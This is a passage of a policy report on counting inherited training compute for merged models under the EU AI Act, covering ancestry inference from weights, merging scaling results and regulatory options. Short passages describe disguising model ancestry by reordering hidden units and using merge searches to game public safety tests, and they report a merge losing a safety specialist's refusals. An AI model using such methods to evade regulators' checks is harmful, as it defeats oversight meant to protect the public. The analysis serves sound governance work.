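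An estimate can also put a model above the threshold when its true total is below it. If the true total is 9 × 10^24, any estimate between about 6.9 × 10^24 and 1.29 × 10^25 is within the margin. Two careful developers could merge the same parents, and only one of them might conclude that it has to notify the Commission. Given the margin, a developer can be sure which side of the threshold a model is on only if the estimate is below about 7.7 × 10^24 or above about 1.43 × 10^25.

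The margin does not change the threshold, because Article 51 refers to the computation actually used and the guidelines cannot amend the article. If better records later show that the total was above 10^25, the Commission could still treat the model as having systemic risk. But a developer who had documented a reasonable estimate would have a strong argument against a fine.

The margin applies to the total, so a developer needs good figures only for the largest training runs. If one run took 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another about 10^24, an error of a factor of two in the second estimate would change the total by at most about 11%.

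### Public estimates and ancestry labels

Epoch AI publishes a database of compute estimates. When Kumar and Manning used it for their forecasts in 2025, it had estimates for about 450 notable models released since 2010. A model counted as notable if it met any of several conditions, such as more than 1,000 citations, a training cost above $1 million or more than a million monthly users. Few ordinary fine-tunes would meet any of them. The database also ran some months behind new releases, so Kumar and Manning did not fit their forecasts to its 2024 entries.

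The accuracy of a public estimate depends on what the developer has disclosed. The database put OpenAI's GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, although OpenAI has not published a figure. Uncertainty about closed models matters little for merging, because outsiders do not have the weights. It matters more when a developer publishes a model's weights but not its token count. If an estimate of 6 × 10^24 FLOP could be off by a factor of two, the true figure is between 3 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25, and the model might be over the EU threshold before anyone merges it.

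Even an accurate public estimate from Epoch AI may not match the legal total, because it leaves out synthetic data generation, which the Commission sometimes counts. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* identifies a need for standardized methods of estimating compute. Article 53(5) lets the Commission set these methods through a delegated act. Until it does, providers are asked to describe their own methods on the Code of Practice's form.

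A developer needs to know a model's parents before looking up their compute. Each model's page on Hugging Face has a field for naming the model it came from, but *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that the field is optional and that nobody verifies it. The paper cites an earlier finding that more than 60% of the site's models had no documented parent. The site hosted 2.9 million models in July 2026.

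### Inferring ancestry from the weights

Researchers can often tell from the weights whether one model descends from another. A fine-tuned copy remains much closer to its base than to a model trained separately. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a compressed copy of Mistral 7B with the original on a scale where 1 means the weights point in the same direction. The copy scored 0.998, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

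The modelDNA tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of the roughly 15 gigabytes in a 7-billion-parameter model. It compares samples of weights from the same positions in each model, along with broader statistics such as how widely the weights vary in each layer. In a test on 13 public models whose developers had documented the parent, it picked the right parent out of eight candidates every time. It also made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models.

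The test was small and left out the hardest comparisons, such as deciding which of two closely related Mistral versions a model came from. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. It does not yet realign layers, so it cannot trace spliced models.

*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a narrower method, which tests whether two models share any ancestry without running either one. Training gives even unrelated models some structure in common, so the method removes that structure before comparing the rest. On small networks and versions of GPT-2, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair, even when one model in an unrelated pair had learned from the other's outputs. In a test on public models, the method correctly identified three relatives of LLaMA-2 and seven unrelated models.

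The score is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which model came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) uses a third model from the same family as a reference point to infer the order. This method identified the parent in 95.3% of language-model pairs. But the user must already know roughly which models belong to the family, and the method is not designed to find all the parents of a merge.

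Of the three, only modelDNA tries to recover several parents, and it needs a list of candidates. It reverses the merging recipe that adds differences from a common base. Given samples of the merged model, the base and two possible parents, it looks for the numbers β₁ and β₂ that best satisfy

merged − base ≈ β₁ × (first parent − base) + β₂ × (second parent − base)

Subtracting the base is essential because two fine-tunes of one base have nearly identical weights, and without this step many different mixtures of them would fit almost equally well. The changes made by separate fine-tuning runs are usually very different, so the tool can calculate how much of each is in the merge.

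Bin Adil and Aamir tested this on merges with published recipes. Monarch-7B combined three parents in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, which the tool estimated as 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still flagged the result as ambiguous, partly because two of the parents had changed in almost the same way. For another merge, its estimates closely matched proportions that varied from layer to layer.

An incomplete list of candidate parents can produce a misleading result. AlphaMonarch-7B is a descendant of Monarch-7B. When the list included Monarch-7B, the tool correctly assigned Monarch-7B a proportion of 1. When the list had only earlier ancestors, the tool assigned 0.44 to one of them, although it did not classify the model as a merge. Any list would also omit parents that their developers never published.

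A developer who wants to hide a model's origins can also reorder its hidden units without changing its behavior. Reordering defeats three of the tool's four kinds of comparison. Retraining on a large enough scale could defeat all four, and none can detect distillation.

For counting compute, these methods mainly let a regulator check a developer's claim that two parents share a base model, at least when nobody has disguised the weights. They cannot show how much compute any model took to train.

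### What a usable ancestry record would contain

An ancestry record needs only one entry for each step in a model's history. The record below covers the earlier example, a model made by averaging three fine-tunes of a 70-billion-parameter base model.

| Model | Parents | How its developer made it | New compute | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | Trained from scratch | 6 × 10^24 | 14.3 trillion tokens |
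| Fine-tunes A, B and C | Base | Further training | 10^23 each | 238 billion tokens each |
| Average | A, B and C | Averaged in equal parts | 3.5 × 10^11 | Operations per parameter |

Each developer records only their own work, so nobody has to decide in advance how to treat shared ancestors. Anyone with the record can calculate the total under all four counting rules. Each entry should have a secure hash of the weights, so two people who name the same base can confirm they mean the same file. Any merge search needs a separate line, since laws may differ on whether it counts. Every estimate needs an error range.

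Providers already enter most of this information in the EU's form, but not all of it is passed on to the people who merge models. The record would also have gaps, because many parent models are exempt from the form as open source, and modifiers below the one-third threshold usually have no documentation duties. The EU could close these gaps by requiring a short entry from anyone who releases a general-purpose model commercially, including those otherwise exempt. For a plain merge, the entry would take a few minutes to complete.

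Companies may object that exact compute figures reveal too much about their methods. They could publish an upper limit instead, which would often be enough to show that a plain merge is under the threshold. When the total is closer to the threshold, the AI Office could collect the exact figures in confidence and tell the person merging the models only whether the merge exceeds it.

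## What inherited compute says about a merged model's abilities

A regulator with a complete ancestry record could calculate all four counts for any merged model. Lawmakers use compute as a stand-in for ability, so it matters which count best reflects what merged models can do.

The simple sum is the easiest to test. Ten fine-tunes of one base, each with a total of 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP, have a simple sum of 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If that figure were a good guide to ability, averaging the ten would produce a model about as capable as one trained with ten times the compute of any parent.

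### How the gains shrink as parents are added

Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) ran the first large study of this question, *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* They fine-tuned Google's PaLM-2 models at four sizes, from 1 billion to 64 billion parameters, into specialists in eight kinds of task, such as summarization and sentiment analysis. They then ran 384 experiments, merging two, four, six or eight specialists at a time. A merged model scored 1 if it did each task as well as the specialist trained for it.

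With an ordinary pre-trained base of 8 billion parameters, merges of two specialists scored 0.66 and merges of eight scored 0.39, even though the simple sum of compute is four times higher for the merges of eight. With a base already tuned to follow instructions, the score fell only from 0.91 to 0.86, so the quality of the shared base mattered much more than the number of specialists merged.

Merging helped with tasks that none of the specialists had trained on. On these tasks, merges of more than six of the larger instruction-tuned specialists beat a single model trained on all eight kinds of training task.

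Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured the effect of extra parents more precisely. They trained nine specialists in subjects such as algebra, biology and programming from each of several Qwen2.5 base models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They then built 10,866 merged models and measured each one's loss, meaning how badly it predicted text it had not seen. The average loss closely followed a simple formula:

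loss ≈ floor + A / (k + b)

Here k is the number of specialists in the merge and b is a small correction. The floor and A depend on the size of the base model, and the floor falls as the base gets larger. If b is zero, adding a second specialist removes half of the loss above the floor, and adding a third specialist removes only another sixth of that original loss. In the experiments, six specialists gave over 90% of the improvement that all nine gave.

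The 1/k pattern comes from averaging. Each specialist's weights differ from the base in some ways that all the specialists share and in others that are unique to it. Averaging k specialists keeps the shared differences, but the unique ones partly cancel out, so their variance shrinks in proportion to 1/k. Near a good set of weights, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from it, so the extra loss shrinks at the same rate. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) also finds diminishing returns, using different mathematics, and derives a point at which a developer should stop adding parents, although its analysis assumes that the parents are adapters.

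Whether merging reduces loss more than a larger training run does seems to depend on model size. Training a model with nine times the parameters on the same text takes nine times the compute, which equals the simple sum of the compute used to train nine specialists. At 0.5 billion parameters, merging all nine cut the loss by 9.5% compared with the average single specialist, while the fitted curves imply that a specialist nine times larger would have cut it by about 27%. At 32 billion parameters, merging cut the loss by 12.8%, while the curves imply a cut of about 10% for a specialist nine times larger.

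The simple sum therefore looks much too high for the small models and about right for the large ones. But the comparison favors merging, because the average single specialist is tested mostly on subjects outside its specialty, and part of the gain comes from undoing that specialization. The estimate for the large models also extrapolates the curves to 288 billion parameters, four times the size of the largest model in the study.

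The stronger evidence against the simple sum is that the gains from adding parents level off. According to the fitted curves, adding more similar specialists after the ninth, however many, would cut the loss by only another 1% to 2% in total, while the simple sum would keep growing in proportion to the number of parents.

### Where merges beat their parents and where they fall short

Wang and colleagues also tested merges on practical tasks. They combined specialists in math, programming, languages, safety and following instructions, all five built from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

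| Test | Average of the five parents | Best parent | Merge of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| School math (GSM8K) | 36.9% | 83.5% | 67.9% |
| Harder math (MATH-500) | 18.0% | 46.8% | 27.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 29.6% | 54.3% | 42.1% |
| Programming (MBPP+) | 48.1% | 55.8% | 56.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 48.5% | 54.0% | 52.8% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 25.1% | 54.5% | 25.1% |
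| Harmful requests refused (HarmBench) | 47.6% | 81.6% | 42.8% |

The merged model beat its best parent on only one of these tests, and by about one point. It usually scored much higher than the average parent but lower than the specialist. Combining fewer models preserved more of each skill. A merge of only the math and programming specialists scored 80.4% on school math and 49.4% on HumanEval+.

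In the last row, which matters most for safety, the safety specialist refused 81.6% of harmful requests, but the merge of all five refused only 42.8%. The merged model's abilities were within the range of its parents', but a regulator who relied on tests of the safety specialist would have badly misjudged the merged model's behavior, and could not have detected the difference from any count of training compute.

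Merges can clearly beat every parent when a task needs a combination of skills that no single parent has. The math models that Akiba and colleagues found by evolutionary search are the best example, since solving math problems in Japanese required one parent's knowledge of the language and another's math skills.

Companies that merge their own models can get better results, because they can train the parents to be compatible. *Command A* (2025) describes how the AI company Cohere built a 111-billion-parameter model. Separate teams trained specialist models from the same instruction-following model, in areas such as programming, reasoning and safety, and Cohere combined them by weighted averaging. The merged model scored 1.8% below the specialists on average. Most of its scores were within 2.5% of the best specialist's, and some were higher. Programming scores fell the most.

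To get this result, Cohere mixed a little data from other subjects into each specialist's training and left specialists out of trial merges one at a time to find any that damaged the others. A small amount of further training then brought many scores up to the specialists' level or higher. More extensive training raised the share of programming comparisons in which human judges preferred the model to OpenAI's GPT-4o from 30.0% to 46.8%. The released model's abilities are therefore not evidence of what plain averaging can do.

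Other merges fail badly even when the parents share a base. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) found that some combinations of tasks caused a huge loss of performance with every merging method they tried. The failures were strongly associated with incompatibility between the models' internal representations of the tasks, and had little to do with conflicts between their weight changes, which many merging methods try to fix. Knowing that two parents share a base, or even inspecting their weights, is therefore not enough to predict whether a merge will work.

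More compute in the parents can also make the merge worse. In language experiments in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), specialists trained for 2,048 steps scored 81.9% on their own tasks, compared with 78.2% for those trained for 256 steps. But with every merging method tested, merges of the longer-trained specialists scored at least 2.4 points lower than merges of the others. Any count that includes inherited compute would be higher for the worse merge. Among Cohere's reasoning models, too, the strongest candidate was sometimes a bad choice for the merge.

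### Averaging versions of one training run

Averaging saved versions of a model from a single training run is more reliable, because the versions are so similar. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, reports experiments on models with up to 200 billion parameters. For a mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active, averaging raised the score on the programming test HumanEval from 54.3 to 61.6.

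Seven points is a large gain for almost no compute, but averaging gave roughly the same benefit as shrinking the training steps, which developers normally do toward the end of a run. The researchers averaged versions from a stage when the steps were still large. In a test on a smaller model, the averaged versions were well ahead early on but ended up about level with a copy trained in the usual way. The gain therefore does not mean that the averaged model performs like a much larger one.

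Averaging 15 versions instead of 3 improved the overall score by less than one point, although it makes the simple sum of their training compute about five times larger. Early in training, averaging versions that were too far apart made the model worse.

According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the released base model is a weighted average of the last six saved versions, and it consistently performs better than any one of them. The six versions span only about 8 billion tokens of training.

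### Which count fits the results

For the average of three fine-tunes from the earlier examples, counting only the largest parent gives 6.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and summing the parents with shared ancestors counted once gives 6.3 × 10^24. The evidence fits both figures, because a merge of closely related models usually performs about as well as its parents, sometimes a little better and often a little worse, and a 3% difference in compute is too small to show up in tests. The simple sum of 1.83 × 10^25 would suggest an improvement over the parents that plain averages rarely achieve.

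The gap between the two better counts grows as developers merge more fine-tunes. For the 32 fine-tunes in the earlier table, counting the base once gives 9.2 × 10^24, which is 1.5 times the largest-parent count. Most of the benefit comes from the first few parents, so the largest-parent count is probably the better guide to ability here. It is also less misleading when someone averages unrelated models. The result is usually useless, yet both sums include every parent's compute.

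The choice of counting method matters most when a developer joins two unrelated models as experts, because counting all the distinct training gives twice the largest-parent count. The evidence is also weakest for this case, because these merging studies used parents that share a base. The joined model probably has most of both parents' skills. It is unclear whether it can also do things that neither parent could, and the answer may depend on how much further training it gets.

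The largest-parent count is therefore a slightly better measure of ability. Counting shared ancestors once is still the better legal rule, because it gives almost the same figure for ordinary merges and doesn't let a developer who combines ten large training runs count only one of them.

Counting only new compute is a much worse guide to a merged model's abilities than either of the other methods. Wang and colleagues averaged nine models with 72 billion parameters each using less than one GPU-hour. A model trained from scratch with so little compute could do nothing useful, but a good merge keeps nearly all its parents' abilities.

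The amount of new compute partly indicates how much the person merging the models has contributed. If the parent models are already public and the merged model is no more capable than they are, that person has added little to the danger. This is a good argument for giving that person lighter duties, but using little new compute does not make the merged model any less capable.

### Training compute as a weakening guide

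Even a perfect count of inherited compute can be only as informative as the parent models' own figures. Epoch AI and co-writers from Google DeepMind argue that those figures are a weaker guide to a model's abilities than they used to be. When European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up between 90% and 99% of a model's training compute, and more pre-training reliably produced a better model. Developers have since relied increasingly on reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning and similar methods to teach a model to work through problems step by step.

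Epoch AI and its co-writers use GPT-4o and o1, an OpenAI reasoning model probably built on it, as their main example. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 50% on hard math problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. They estimate that the reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that the same amount of extra pre-training would have barely changed the scores. OpenAI has not published the compute figures, and some of the improvement came from letting o1 think for longer before answering.

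DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, is a clearer case because it requires less guesswork. Its score on a 2024 math competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model.

When Epoch AI and its co-writers published these figures in 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. That pace could not last long once reasoning training made up a large part of the total, but it could leave regulators with a total that mixes two kinds of compute with very different effects.

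This affects merges because a developer who copies a model's weights also copies the results of its reasoning training. Suppose one team spends 6 × 10^23 FLOP on reasoning training for a base model that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and someone adds the resulting weight changes to another team's fine-tune of the same base. If the merge works, the merged model may reason much better than the fine-tune, but the reasoning training adds only a tenth of the base's compute to the merged model's inherited total.

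Epoch AI and its co-writers accept the usual reply that a compute threshold is only a first filter, meant to find models that deserve a closer look. They expect the most advanced abilities to keep appearing in the models with the most compute. But *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, which also defends thresholds as filters, acknowledges that many techniques used after pre-training improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. With such an improvement, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could perform like an ordinary one at the EU's 10^25 threshold.

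Using inherited compute as a first filter works well when it flags too many models, since a closer look can clear the harmless ones, but less well when it misses a dangerous model, because nobody may look further. For ordinary merges, though, the merged model's total usually indicates its abilities about as well as the parents' totals indicated theirs.

### What the alternatives would do with an individual's merge

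Suppose an individual averages three fine-tunes of a powerful public model and uploads the result. Instead of counting the merged model's compute, regulators could rely on capability tests, designate dangerous models one at a time, or place duties only on large developers.

Capability tests measure what regulators care about more directly than inherited compute does, and the same tests would apply to the merge whatever its ancestry. They would also detect a failed merge, a lost tendency to refuse harmful requests, or an unexpectedly good combination of skills. The individual could run simple tests. Running a merge with 70 billion parameters on 10,000 questions, at 500 tokens each, takes 7 × 10^17 FLOP, or about half an hour on the chip from the opening example.

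Testing for serious dangers is much harder. According to the law journal article, checking whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes rare expertise and sometimes secret information. Small changes in a question's wording can change scores, and a poor score does not prove that a model lacks an ability. No standard set of tests exists. An individual could not do this work alone, so a law that required it would in practice ban most hobbyists from releasing merges of powerful models, unless a government or a large company did the testing for them.

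Another objection in the article is that developers learn the test results only after paying to train the model. This is a serious problem for a company planning a $100 million training run, but not for someone whose merge took a few minutes. Cheating is a bigger concern for merges. If the tests were public, a developer could use a merge search to find a model that scored just below the limit but was still dangerous in other ways.

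Under case-by-case designation, which the EU already has as a backup to its threshold, the individual would have no special duties unless a regulator designated the merge. This would spare almost every hobbyist, and the regulator could consider any kind of evidence. But a small staff would first have to find the dangerous merge. By the time the regulator acted, other people might have downloaded the weights, and an order to the individual would not delete their copies.

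Duties attached to large developers would usually not apply to the individual, however capable the merge was. California's SB 53 already limits its heavier duties this way, through a revenue test. Epoch AI and its co-writers suggest regulating organizations as one way to avoid disputes over which compute counts, since nobody would have to trace the merge's ancestry. They also suggest regulating particular uses of AI. Such rules would cover a company that used the individual's merge to screen job applicants, but would not stop a criminal from using it to write malware.

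A developer-based rule doesn't cover individuals who can now make a highly capable model without being large developers. Lawmakers could partly fix this weakness by requiring large developers to consider likely merges before they publish a model's weights, as California's SB 1047 would have done for derivatives generally. A company could easily test what happens when someone averages its model with a fine-tune that no longer refuses dangerous requests, and could still decide not to publish.

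Most of the duties are better placed on the company that releases a parent model than on the person who averages the weights. Evidence suggests that a merge's abilities come mainly from its parents, and the company can test its model before the weights become public. But it cannot test the model in combination with fine-tunes that nobody has made yet, so regulators would still need the power to act against a particular merge and enough staff to find it.
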